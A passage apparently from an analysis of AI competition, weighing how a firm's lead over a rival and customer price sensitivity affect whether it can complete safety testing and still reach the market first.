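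A's position against C depends mostly on the size of A's lead. Varying price sensitivity across its whole range changes sales by about $1.2 billion, less than 3 percent of A's revenue, whereas varying the lead across its plausible range takes A from losing first place to keeping it by more than four months. With a lead near the top of that range, A can do the safety work and stay first even without the subsidies. With a lead near the bottom, A would be slightly late even with much larger subsidies, and only a shorter test, a slower rival or a rule that also binds C would restore its position.

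The inputs probably move together, which makes the bad cases worse than the table shows. *State of AI* attributes low price sensitivity partly to customers who willingly pay more for quality. If C had the better model for a few weeks, some of those customers would lose their reason to pay A's higher price, so a short lead and high price sensitivity could easily occur together.
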